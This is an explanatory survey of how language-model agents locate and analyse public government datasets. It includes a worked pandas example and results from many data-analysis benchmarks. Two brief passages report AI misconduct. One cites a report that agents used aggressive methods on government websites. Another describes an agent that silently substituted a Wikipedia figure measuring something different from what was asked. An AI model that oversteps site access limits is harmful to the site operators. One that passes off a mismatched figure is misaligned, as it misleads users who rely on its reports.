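# How well language-model agents analyse public datasets, and what errors they make

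## What does an agent do when it analyses a public dataset?

Governments, statistical offices and international bodies publish data on subjects such as vaccinations, school budgets, household incomes and air quality. People increasingly put questions about such data to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and expect a number in reply. A model that only writes text must take the number from what it learned in training or from figures the user pasted in. An *agent* is a language model that works in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and using it to choose the next step. For data analysis, the main tool is a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, usually in Python. *InfiAgent-DABench* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's Advanced Data Analysis, a feature of ChatGPT, as the first commercial agent that effectively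 analysed users' files in this way.

### The agent and its harness

A language model cannot run code. It produces text that may include a program, and other software, called the *harness*, has to pick out the program, run it and pass the output back. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such harness. At each turn the model writes its reasoning and then a block of Python. The harness runs the block and appends whatever the code printed to the text that the model reads at the next turn. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of more code. The code runs in a container, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer, where it can read the data files but not alter them. Variables stay in memory between turns, so a table loaded at the start is still available ten turns later.

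The model receives only the parts of a dataset that its code prints. For a file with a million rows, the agent normally prints the column names and perhaps the first five rows, and works from those. If row 40,000 has a different date format, the agent will detect it only if its code fails there or checks for it.

Harnesses differ a good deal, but *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 45 systems, describes their common parts: a profile that sets the agent's role, a memory, a planner that breaks the task into steps, and an action module that runs code or calls other tools. Some systems use a single model throughout, while others have a manager model that assigns parts of the work to specialised models. An agent working with public data also needs tools that reach the web so that it can fetch the file. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July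 2025, had a visual browser, a text-only browser, a terminal for running commands, and direct access to APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from a server (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025).

A test score reflects both the model and its harness, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. In *EvoDS*, Yang, Ning and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in seven different harnesses on the same set of data-analysis questions. Its accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 92.4%.

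### Tables, microdata and metadata

Public data comes in two broad forms, published tables and *microdata*. A published table holds totals, such as vaccinations per district per day. Microdata has one row per person, household or firm, usually with names and addresses removed. With a published table, the agent must find the right rows and columns, and it cannot recover a breakdown that the publisher left out. Microdata allows almost any breakdown, but the agent must do the counting itself. In survey microdata, it must also apply weights, because each respondent stands for many people.

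Public datasets often contain only totals. New York City requires food-delivery apps to report their orders, consumer spending and courier earnings, and publishes the totals each quarter. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Argo-Bench* that the records of individual orders stay private because releasing them would expose the platforms' customers, couriers and margins. An agent can therefore work out average courier pay for a quarter from the public figures, but not how pay varied between couriers.

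Either kind of file needs *metadata*, the description that comes with a dataset. The most useful part is generally the data dictionary, which lists what each column and code means. Without it, a 9 in a column headed "children" could mean nine children or a refusal to answer. An agent can make up for some missing metadata by looking at the data. OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* describes a system for the company's own tables that retrieves stored descriptions and staff notes, and queries a table directly when the notes are missing or out of date. Querying a public file can also help, but an agent that can see a column holds dates may still be unable to tell whether 03/04/2025 means 3 April or 4 March.

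### From question to number

Rahman and colleagues divide data science into six stages, from understanding the business need and acquiring data through exploration, feature engineering, model building and interpretation to deployment and monitoring. Much of this concerns predictive models, and a person who wants one figure from a public dataset needs a shorter sequence: settle the question, find the data, read the metadata, load the file and convert its values, filter the rows, compute, and report. Several of these steps, including goal understanding, filtering and transformation, appear as separate sub-tasks in the research that *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025) maps. Of the papers it covers, 41 deal with data analysis and only 23 with collecting and preparing the data (a paper can count under both).

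In an invented example of the sequence, a county of 7,500 people publishes this file of first vaccinations by district and sex. The file stores every number with a comma as text, shown here in quotation marks.

| date | district | female | male | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03/04/2025 | North | "1,300" | 950 | "2,250" |
| 03/04/2025 | South | 900 | "1,050" | "1,950" |
| 04/03/2025 | North | 700 | 800 | "1,500" |
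| 04/03/2025 | South | 600 | 700 | "1,300" |

A user asks how many people in the county were vaccinated in April 2025.

The agent has to settle what the user is asking for, which here is a number of people, not doses. This file covers only first vaccinations, and each person has only one, so the two counts are the same, though they would differ in a file of all doses. The user doesn't specify a district or sex, so the answer should cover every district and sex.

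To find the data, the agent searches the county's data portal, picks the file of first vaccinations by date, and checks that it covers April 2025. A portal may well hold similar files for other years or for booster doses.

**The agent reads the metadata.** In this example, the data dictionary gives three facts the agent needs: dates are written day first, each row counts only the vaccinations given on that date rather than a running total, and "total" is the sum of "female" and "male".

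**Load and convert.** The agent loads the file into memory, reads the date 03/04/2025 as 3 April, and removes commas so that the text "2,250" becomes the number 2250.

**Filter.** The two rows dated 3 April stay. The two March rows go.

**Compute.** The remaining totals are 2,250 and 1,950, which add up to 4,200.

The agent reports that 4,200 people received a first vaccination in April 2025. Ideally, it also names the file it used and the date format it assumed, so that a reader can check the answer.

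In Python, with the widely used data library pandas, the middle of this takes five lines:

```python
df = pd.read_csv("first_vaccinations.csv", dtype=str)
df["date"] = pd.to_datetime(df["date"], format="%d/%m/%Y")
df["total"] = df["total"].str.replace(",", "").astype(int)
april = df[(df["date"] >= "2025-04-01") & (df["date"] < "2025-05-01")]
print(april["total"].sum())
```

The first line reads every value as text to prevent automatic conversion. The second specifies that the day comes before the month in dates. The third removes the commas from the totals and converts them to whole numbers, the fourth keeps only the April rows, and the last prints 4200.

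A careful agent would use another turn to check the total. Adding the columns for women (1,300 + 900 = 2,200) and men (950 + 1,050 = 2,000) gives the same 4,200. The total is also below the county's population, as a count of people has to be. These checks are quick, and they matter because a mistake in handling dates or commas, or in choosing rows, can produce a wrong total without any error message.

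An agent rarely goes through the stages once and in order. It may load the file, find text where it expected numbers, and only then look for the data dictionary. If a total looks strange, the agent may go back and reconsider the question.

### Measuring whether the answer is right

Researchers build *benchmarks* to measure how often agents answer such questions correctly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and the answer treated as correct for each task is the *ground truth*. The county file could be used for a small task in which the agent receives the file, its dictionary and the question, and the ground truth is 4,200. The scoring rule would determine whether "about 4,200" counts as correct.

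Hu and colleagues' benchmark contains a real task of about the same size. The agent receives a table of ship passengers and must add together two columns that count relatives on board, then correlate the total with the passengers' fares. The instructions rule out any further cleaning of the data and require an answer to two decimal places. In the worked example, the code printed 0.2051... and the agent answered 0.21, which matched the ground truth. Without the ban on further cleaning, an analyst might first drop incomplete rows and reach a different but defensible figure.

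A model's output varies between runs, so a single attempt per task gives a noisy measure of its ability. Many researchers therefore report *pass@1*, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt, averaged over repeated attempts. If an agent tried the county question ten times and gave the correct answer, 4,200, in eight of them, its pass@1 on that task would be 80%. Pass@1 can overstate how reliable an agent is when people use it repeatedly. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³).

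Early tests were narrower than this, giving a model a small table or the layout of a database and asking for an answer or a query. Spider, from 2018, had 1,034 tasks in which the model turned a question into a database query, and the later DS-1000 had a thousand problems in which it completed a piece of Python. Neither required an agent to open a file, run code and react to the output. InfiAgent-DABench, from January 2024, did. It has 257 public questions about 52 data files, and Hu and colleagues report a full set of 603 questions and 124 files. GPT-4 scored highest of the 34 models they tested, at 78.99%. *DSBench* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, September 2024) used longer and messier tasks. It took 466 analysis questions from ModelOff, a competition in which people solve business problems in Excel, and 74 prediction tasks from the competition site Kaggle. The tests included GPT-4o, and the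 best agent solved 34.12% of the analysis questions.

Both sets of scores are now out of date. ChatGPT agent scored 89.9% on DSBench's analysis questions in July 2025, against 64.1% for humans, according to OpenAI figures reported in the news article *ChatGPT’s new AI agent can browse the web and create PowerPoint slideshows*. On a cleaned-up version of the InfiAgent-DABench questions, Nie and colleagues measured 91.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 89.5% for GPT-5.1 in January 2026. The older GPT-4o got 92.3%, which suggests that the questions no longer separate strong models. Yang and colleagues, who call the tasks relatively simple, got 91.1% in June 2026 from an agent built on a model with only 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. Guessing explains little of the InfiAgent-DABench scores, because accuracy fell by 86.8% when Nie and colleagues withheld the data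 files. Accuracy fell by only 40.5% on QRData, a benchmark of statistical and causal questions, so models may be able to get a good part of their score there without using the data.

Scores on database queries have also risen. Spider 2.0-Snow, a much harder successor to Spider, draws two thirds of its questions from public datasets, and Tomitsuka and colleagues report that the best score on it rose from 23.8% at its release to 96.7% in September 2026. These scores measure agreement with an answer key, and an audit by Jin and colleagues found that 62.8% of the released queries in that key were wrong, so the 96.7% is a poor guide to how often the agents were right. Argo-Bench, from October 2026, tests longer tasks. It has 210 of them, set in a simulated delivery company with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows, and the agent must often act on its findings, for example by banning fraudulent accounts.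 Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of 14 models, solved 34.8% of the tasks. That score does not carry over to public datasets, because the tasks use company data that is far larger than most files on a government portal. However, Tomitsuka and colleagues also found that models often analysed the wrong quantity, which could happen with even a very small file.

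## Can agents find and download the right data?

InfiAgent-DABench and DSBench supply the data files with each task. Someone who asks how many people a county vaccinated in April rarely has the file, so the agent must find the dataset that contains the answer and download it from the publisher's website, or recognise that no published dataset contains it. Test results on these steps range from complete failure to near-perfect scores. Much of the variation seems to come from differences in the agents' tools and in how hard it is to identify the right file.

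### Downloading from a known website

The worst results come from the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. In *From Simple to Impossible*, Lovin and Wallsten (2025) asked six models to get data from the national broadband map, where the US Federal Communications Commission publishes which locations have internet service and what kind. Each model operated a Chrome browser on a remote computer using screenshots, and received a new one after each click or other action. Each run had a limit of 50 steps.

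All four tasks concerned fibre coverage in Iowa. In the easiest, Lovin and Wallsten told the agent to click "Download" and get the most recent fibre data. In another, they asked for the same file without mentioning the button. In a third, they asked for "all the fiber data for Iowa", meaning every release since the map began. In the last, they asked how many locations gained fibre in each year between December 2022 and December 2024, so the agent had to download several releases and compare them. Each model attempted each task 25 times, except Claude 3.5, which Anthropic withdrew before the last task.

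| Model | Latest file, exact instructions | Latest file, vaguer instructions | All releases | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI computer-use preview | 80% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 4% | 16% | 0% | not run |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 4% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 76% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 72% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
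| Gemini 2.5 computer-use preview (October 2025) | 76% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 52% | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The averages for the latest file understate how often the agents downloaded it, because a run counted as a full success only if the agent downloaded the right file once and did not open it. Claude 3.7 got the right file in all 25 runs with exact instructions, but in 24 of them it downloaded the file again, apparently without detecting that it already had it. If runs in which the agent downloaded the file repeatedly or opened it without being asked also count, the averages rise to about 81% and 87%. Claude 3.5 accounted for most of the remaining failures. It would choose Iowa from a menu and then try to scroll down the page with the menu still open, which changed the selection to Louisiana.

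When the prompt asked for all the data, the agents mostly downloaded only the newest release. Only Gemini opened the menu of earlier releases, and it didn't select one. Claude Sonnet 4 also downloaded some summary files in 68% of its runs, which was closer to the request but still not what Lovin and Wallsten wanted. Lovin and Wallsten could do the task themselves in 55 seconds, while the models' failed attempts took about seven minutes.

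On the yearly-gains task, OpenAI's model missed at least one year in 68% of runs. Agents most often missed 2023, which the question implies but does not name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 downloaded all three years in every run, but then kept repeating the same downloads. OpenAI's model and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes got as far as opening a file in LibreOffice, a free office suite, but the files were very large and the agents opened only one at a time. No model tried to write a script. Gemini could not have finished the task because its tool supported only web browsing.

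Lovin and Wallsten conclude that agents face "fundamental capability barriers" and that a task's complexity matters much more than its wording. In their regression, vaguer instructions lowered the rate of full success by 8.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The chance of any progress fell by 23.8 points when a task required several years of data, and by another 36.7 points when it required analysis.

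An unclear prompt could also explain some of their results. The 8.6-point estimate comes only from the two latest-file tasks, where there is little to misunderstand. "All the fiber data for Iowa" is a much looser request, and it could easily mean every row in the current release. Agents never downloaded all three years when asked for "all" the data, but they did in about 55% of runs once the prompt named December 2022 and December 2024. Lovin and Wallsten concede that the prompt could have been clearer. The harness may also have caused some of the repeated downloads. For the Claude and Gemini models, it condensed the record of earlier steps every five responses, and a model will probably repeat a download that is missing from its record.

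Evidence from government websites counts against blaming screenshots for agents' trouble with navigation. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) compared using screenshots with reading the page's underlying code on sites in 166 countries. The agents had to find the service for obtaining a birth certificate, then rate how well the site had worked for them on a ten-point scale, and another model audited the scores. The two methods differed by only 0.06 points on average, with screenshots doing better in 82 countries and page code in 83. However, the task didn't involve a data file. In the analysis task, the agents were probably hindered less by screenshots than by having to click and type on a screen without a code interpreter.

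Agents also scored low on *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026), a broader browser test with 870 tasks on 29 websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agent starts at a given web address, finds the data, analyses it and sometimes acts on the result, for example by posting it on a forum. The best agent, GPT-5.1 in a harness called BrowserUse, succeeded on 22.2% of all tasks and 38.1% of the easy ones. Six people with data-science experience, working on the same sites with up to 30 minutes per task, succeeded on about 90% of the tasks they attempted. They attempted only tasks with a reference answer, so the comparison is not exact.

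The harness made a large difference. GPT-4o succeeded on 1.0% of the tasks in a basic harness and 12.9% in BrowserUse, which Hsu and colleagues had adapted to turn data files on web pages into tables that the agent could query. Some agents looked in the wrong place, including one that went to the American Physical Therapy Association instead of the American Public Transportation Association. Another agent saw that a search filter had not taken effect but kept trying to apply it the same way for dozens of steps.

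The overall WebDS score also covers tasks unrelated to public data, such as buying a laptop or deleting a product review. Scores on public-data topics were only a little higher than the overall score. GPT-4o in BrowserUse solved 20.8% of the tasks on economics and markets and 16.0% of those on health.

Many publishers let users get data without a browser, and some newer systems do this. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system in which one agent's only job is to fetch US census and survey data. It searches three sources of published tables and microdata through a single interface and downloads what the analysis needs. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), the agent writes a program that requests figures directly from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, which avoids the menus and buttons that caused so much trouble on the broadband map. However, each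 of the 30 Eurostat tasks names its dataset, so the tasks test whether the agent can write the request and choose the right figures within the dataset, but not whether it can find the dataset.

In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported in September that agents apparently looking for public data had used aggressive methods on government sites. The researchers found no case in which an agent obtained anything non-public.

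### Picking the right file from many

A portal may hold hundreds of datasets with similar names, so an agent can download the wrong one even if its tools work perfectly. *OGD4All* (Siebenmann, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for the city of Zurich's open data that chooses datasets in a separate step from analysing them. The system converts each dataset's metadata into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A language model turns the user's question into up to three searches in German, the language of the metadata, and the system returns the datasets whose embeddings are closest to each search. A question about "bicycles in the city" can therefore match a dataset described only as "urban cycling", which a keyword search would miss. The model then reads the candidates, keeps those it judges relevant and passes them to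 a second agent, which writes and runs the analysis code.

To test the system, Siebenmann and colleagues wrote 199 questions and had 11 models search a pool of 430 datasets. Of these questions, 169 have an answer in the data, and 31% of those require two or more datasets. The best model, GPT-4.1 from 2025, found 94% of the relevant datasets on average. In the analysis stage, it answered 98.2% of the answerable questions correctly, as judged by a language model that compared its answers with the correct ones. GPT-4.1-mini reached 91.7% at about a fifteenth of the cost. The four models that have downloadable weights, or whose developers usually release them, scored between 60.9% and 69.2%.

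The 98.2% score covers only the analysis, because Siebenmann and colleagues gave the models the correct datasets for those runs. A user who also needs the model to find the data should expect a lower success rate. The benchmark used only short, unambiguous questions with one right answer each, and its datasets came from a single city and had usable metadata. Siebenmann and colleagues consider the benchmark saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models.

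*CoDA-Bench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test. Agents work in a file system with an average of 980 files and answer questions such as which five genres are most common among TV shows. They get no file names or column descriptions. The data comes from Kaggle, where users share public datasets and notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results.

Zhang and colleagues looked for files that resemble the right ones, because random files would have been easy to rule out. They linked two datasets if the same notebook used both, and gave the link more weight if more notebooks did. An algorithm then grouped closely linked datasets into communities. Each task's environment contains a whole community, so an agent looking for one file about films must pick it out from many others about films and television.

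Zhang and colleagues also drew the questions from the notebooks. They took a number that a notebook had produced, reran the code to confirm it, and had a language model write a question with that number as its answer. They scored each task in two ways. *Discovery accuracy* is the share of tasks in which the agent's solution uses exactly the files listed in the answer key. *Execution accuracy* is the share in which the final answer is correct, allowing for differences such as rounding and capital letters. The hard subset contains 119 tasks that need at least two files and more than 30 lines of code. They ran the tests in 2026.

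| Harness and model | Right files | Right answer | Right answer, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 61.1% | 49.6% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 60.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.9% | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.3% | 51.9% | 45.4% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.9% | 49.0% | 36.1% |
| OpenHands, Kimi-K2.6 | 71.5% | 43.8% | 37.0% |

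The agent that was best at finding files still used the wrong set in 17% of tasks. However, discovery accuracy counts a task as failed if the agent uses a single unnecessary file, even if that file doesn't harm the answer. This may be why GPT-5.5 gave nearly as many correct answers in Codex CLI as in Mini-SWE-agent, although its discovery accuracy was 8 percentage points lower in Codex CLI.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of having to search more directly by telling agents where the right files were. This raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5 in OpenHands on the hard subset from 44.5% to 68.9%. Finding the files accounts for a good part of the difficulty, but about three in ten answers were still wrong when the agent was told where they were. Accuracy was lower in communities where relevant files made up a smaller share of the total and where the files were larger. In several communities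 with more than 8 gigabytes of data, it was almost zero.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately made the tasks harder than a random sample of questions would be. A language model rewrote each question, and a group of models, drawn at random from a pool, tried to answer it. If more than a set share of them succeeded, the rewriting model used the successful attempts to look for ways to make the question harder. If fewer succeeded, the rewriting model checked the question for defects, such as ambiguous wording or missing information, and repaired any it found. People then reviewed the 1,153 remaining questions and accepted 1,009.

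A score of 61.1% on such questions is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent would succeed on everyday questions, which are probably easier. Models also fail when a question is ambiguous, so the reviewers may have mistaken some ambiguous questions for difficult ones.

Finding the right data is harder still in a collection the size of a national portal. *LakeQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines files from data.gov, the US government's open-data portal, with English Wikipedia into a collection of about 40 million files. Its 1,007 questions require an average of 13 documents each. For one question, the agent has to identify the neighbourhoods around Clinton Hill in Brooklyn, list their elementary schools, keep those with very small classes, and find which of these had the fewest violent incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 32.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered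 18.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45.9% correctly, but Wang and colleagues ran it on only 135 of the questions because of its cost.

For the same subset, they recorded how far the agents got on each question:

| Furthest point reached | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search returned none of the required datasets | 31 | 20 |
| Search returned at least one, but the agent opened none | 56 | 19 |
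| Agent downloaded a required file but never used it | 4 | 2 |
| Agent used a required file and answered wrongly | 20 | 49 |
| Correct answer | 24 | 45 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that finding documents is the main obstacle. This clearly fits GPT-5.2, which most often failed by skipping a required dataset that appeared in its search results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually failed later, after opening at least one required file. But one file is seldom enough to answer these questions, and on average the model opened only 13% of the documents listed in the answer key. Missing data could well explain many of its 49 wrong answers too.

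Newer models have raised the LakeQA scores. In *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (October 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.0% with ordinary tools and 55.0% with a set of tools built up for the collection. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 35.8% to 57.5%. In one example, the agent without the added tools spent its first steps listing folders and searching file names for "crime" and "Albany", while the added tools supplied the location of a county crime dataset. Sonnet 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 with the added tools, so its lower score without them was probably due at least partly to trouble finding files.

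### Questions the data cannot answer

Sometimes an agent should respond that the data does not exist. If the county's vaccination file stopped in March 2025, it would contain no figure for April, and an agent that reported one would mislead its user. OGD4All tested for this with 30 questions that Zurich's data could not answer. When the model finds no relevant dataset, the system tells the user so and stops before running any analysis code.

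GPT-4.1 did best of the 11 models and rejected nearly all of the unanswerable questions. Siebenmann and colleagues also report *answerability*, the share of all 199 questions that a model correctly sorts into answerable and unanswerable, but a model that never rejected anything would still score 85% (169 of 199). The 30 unanswerable questions are also too few to establish a low error rate, since even a model that rejected all of them could plausibly fail on up to about 10% of such questions.

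The test mostly concerns whether a relevant dataset exists, but a relevant dataset may not contain enough data to answer the question. GPT-4.1 gave few wrong answers in the analysis stage, and one of the most common causes was misunderstanding data that might have been insufficient.

An agent with access to the whole web can also turn to another source when the right one fails. In a WebDS task, the agent could not get the number of an artist's releases from the music database MusicBrainz, so it took a total from Wikipedia, which counts releases differently. The user therefore receives a published figure that measures something slightly different from what they asked for.

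Agents may also skip the search and answer from what the model learned in training. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about government services in Canada, the United States and Australia, such as fees and deadlines. The questions draw on web pages, so the results are weak evidence of how well agents handle datasets, but they do show whether models consulted government sources. Gemini 3 Flash searched the web for 13.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V3.2 for 99.8%. When models cited sources, an average of 63% to 71% of the links, depending on the model, led to government sites with authority over the question.

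Frequent searching did not guarantee correct answers. DeepSeek V3.2 got 51.1% right, against 62.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78.3%, while five people with a search engine and no time limit averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions. On average, 72.1% of a model's wrong answers came when it had not searched or had not found the right page, and it answered all of those questions correctly once Liu and colleagues gave it the page.

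## How accurate are agents on tables from government portals?

After finding the right file, an agent usually still has to compute the answer from the data. Three benchmarks test this step on real public data. DataGovBench uses files from government portals, mostly as published. The Data Agent Benchmark uses open datasets that were deliberately made messy, and KramaBench tests whether agents can reproduce findings from published studies and reports.

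### DataGovBench

Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues introduced DataGovBench in *Data Analysis in the Wild* (July 2026). (An unrelated benchmark from December 2025, also called DataGovBench, concerns data governance.) They downloaded every dataset from 53 open-data websites, most of them government portals, and kept the datasets that had a text description, a licence allowing redistribution, and at least one file with more than 5,000 rows. That left 178 datasets from 23 of the sites. The Canadian, US and Californian portals supplied 70% of these datasets.

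The tables average about 210,000 rows and 18 columns, and the largest has 11.9 million rows. More than a third of the datasets contain several tables, and 57% come with a data dictionary or similar document. Indiana's arrest data, for example, has a separate file for each quarter. According to its description, the counts by offence category can add up to more than the total, because one arrest can fall into several categories. An agent that overlooks this and adds up the categories will count some arrests twice.

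Hasegawa and colleagues gave four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash) a summary of each dataset and had them propose questions and vote for the best. They kept up to ten questions per dataset, 1,840 in all. Each model then wrote code to answer these questions. If all four produced the same answer, the researchers dropped the question as too easy. People with data-analysis experience reviewed the rest, rewording questions, correcting code and rejecting questions they considered unsuitable. A second group checked the remaining questions.

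| What happened to the question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped because all four models agreed | 114 | 6% |
| Dropped because the documentation was missing or insufficient | 550 | 30% |
| Dropped as ambiguous | 354 | 19% |
| Dropped because the answer would be uninformative | 611 | 33% |
| Kept | 211 | 11% |

Dropping the questions on which the models agreed lowers the scores. The effect could be large, because the rule removed 114 questions and only 211 remain. Hasegawa and colleagues consider it small because the rule removed only 6% of the candidates. If the 114 had survived human review at the same rate as the other candidates, about 12%, the benchmark would contain 14 more easy questions. The best agent, which scored 39%, would score 43% if it got all of those right. If all 114 had survived and it got them all right, it would score 61%. The true figure is somewhere between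 43% and 61%, since a question that four models answer identically is seldom ambiguous and more than 12% of the 114 would therefore probably have survived.

Other exclusions make the test easier than real use. Almost half of the candidate questions were dropped because they were ambiguous or lacked the documentation needed to answer them, and people who use portals run into both problems. In one of the paper's examples, a table has separate columns for calendar year and fiscal year, so a question about "the year" has two defensible answers. An agent working for a real user would have to notice the ambiguity and either ask which year the user meant or state which one it chose.

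Of the 211 items, called *question sets*, 95 contain a single question and 116 contain several linked ones, for a total of 414 questions. Hasegawa and colleagues tested each model in two ways. Without an agent, the model saw the first ten rows of each table and wrote its code once. With their Answer Agent, the model received a summary of every column, such as the range of a numeric column or the categories in a text column. It could also revise code that failed, and a further check looked for bad output such as an empty chart.

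| Model | Whole sets right, no agent | Whole sets right, with agent | Individual questions right, with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.0% | 39.3% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.7% | 38.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 28.9% | 34.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 24.2% | 27.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 13.4% | 19.9% | 30.9% |
| Devstral-Small | 15.2% | 18.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 12.3% | 18.6% | 28.0% |
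| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 3.8% | 9.5% | 14.0% |
| TableGPT2-7B | 5.7% | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by only one in the number of sets they got fully right, so they are effectively tied. The last six models in the table have downloadable weights and are small enough for an office to run on its own hardware, which may appeal to an agency with confidential data. None of them got more than a fifth of the sets fully right. TableGPT2, which was built specifically for tables, was among the worst.

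These scores are far below the roughly 90% that GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o got on InfiAgent-DABench. Some of the drop is probably because the tables are larger, each dataset has several tables, and the questions paraphrase column names instead of quoting them. Hasegawa and colleagues also tried the agent that came with InfiAgent-DABench. It scored close to zero on their questions, and they left it out of the comparison.

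The score on individual questions is more relevant to someone who wants one number from a file, though it also includes questions that call for a chart. In a separate comparison on the 145 items with text answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.5% when it wrote Python and 24.1% when it wrote SQL, the standard language for database queries. An agent limited to SQL may therefore do much worse than the same model would with Python.

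The Answer Agent follows a fixed sequence of steps, so a model cannot run code to inspect a suspicious column before deciding how to proceed, as it can in general coding harnesses such as Claude Code. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dates from February 2026. Both facts suggest that DataGovBench scores understate what the strongest agents could do on the same files in late 2026.

### The Data Agent Benchmark

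Data from a government portal may be large, but it usually comes as a single file with consistent codes. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) built the Data Agent Benchmark to test agents on scattered, inconsistent data. They interviewed people at six companies about the data the companies' agents struggle with. Because that data is private, they introduced the same problems into open datasets. The latest version of the benchmark has 104 questions on 17 datasets, including US federal spending, patents, software vulnerabilities, book reviews and share prices.

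Ma and colleagues computed the correct answers from the original data, then damaged the data in several ways. In some tables, they replaced a numeric column with text in inconsistent formats, so one contract's value might read "1.5M" and another's "one million five hundred thousand dollars". They deleted columns that would have given the answer away and had GPT-4o work the values into sentences in another column. They also altered the identifiers that link tables, for instance by swapping the digit 0 with the letter O, as a scanner might. They spread each dataset over at least two database systems, which may need different query languages.

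The agent receives the question, a description of the databases and a file of hints about the damage. Ma and colleagues ran each model five times on every question, with network access turned off so that agents could not download the original data. These are the average pass@1 scores, with some of the individual datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | GPT-5.5 (Codex) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (ReAct) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) |
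|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 datasets | 104 | 57% | 52% | 48% |
| Federal spending | 10 | 50% | 40% | 34% |
| Civic projects and their funding | 10 | 20% | 34% | 32% |
| Software vulnerabilities | 10 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Questions adapted from KramaBench | 10 | 74% | 28% | 64% |
| Patents | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even with five attempts at each question, the best agent got at least one correct answer on an average of 70% of the questions. A user without an answer key wouldn't know which of the five answers to trust.

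Ma and colleagues calculate the overall scores by averaging the questions within each dataset and then averaging the 17 datasets. A dataset about software packages has only two questions, so each counts five times as much as a question about federal spending. Weighting all 104 questions equally would give about 55% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Claude and 48% for Gemini, which reverses the order of the last two. The benchmark therefore gives no good reason to prefer either Claude or Gemini, although Gemini's run cost $294 and Claude's $705.

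The questions about the federal spending dataset are the most like ordinary questions about government data. One asks how many Department of Defense contract awards are worth more than $1 million. An agent could answer this in a few lines of code if the data were clean, but it must first interpret amounts written in many different styles. Some other questions require it to match award numbers that Ma and colleagues altered separately in two tables. The scores of 50%, 40% and 34% are therefore a poor estimate of accuracy on the spending data the government publishes. They also come from only ten questions, too few to rank the models reliably.

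Portal users rarely get hints like these. Without them, the overall scores changed by no more than 4 percentage points, but on federal spending the agents never discovered the altered award numbers and returned wrong answers. A real file with an undocumented defect could produce the same result.

Results for other models are harder to interpret because two versions of the benchmark are in use. In March 2026, EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL were still requesting results on an earlier version, with 54 questions on 12 datasets, for the public leaderboard on their *Data Agent Benchmark* page. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) still used that version in September. Ma and colleagues count 29 leaderboard submissions in the benchmark's first five months. They also ran three models in one shared harness on 54 of the cheaper questions from 12 datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60%, Claude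 Opus 4.6 scored 55% and GPT-5.2 scored 29%. Gemini's score was 8 points higher than on the full set in the same type of harness, so the smaller set is probably easier. Scores from the 54-question version are not comparable with the 57%.

### KramaBench

Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues (2025) built the 104 tasks in *KramaBench* from the findings of scientific papers, financial reports and infographics whose underlying data was available. They wrote a program to solve each task, and two people who had not designed the task worked out a solution independently. When the solutions differed because a task's wording was unclear, the researchers changed the wording. About 60% of the tasks meet the benchmark's definition of hard, which is that they need several files and a longer series of steps.

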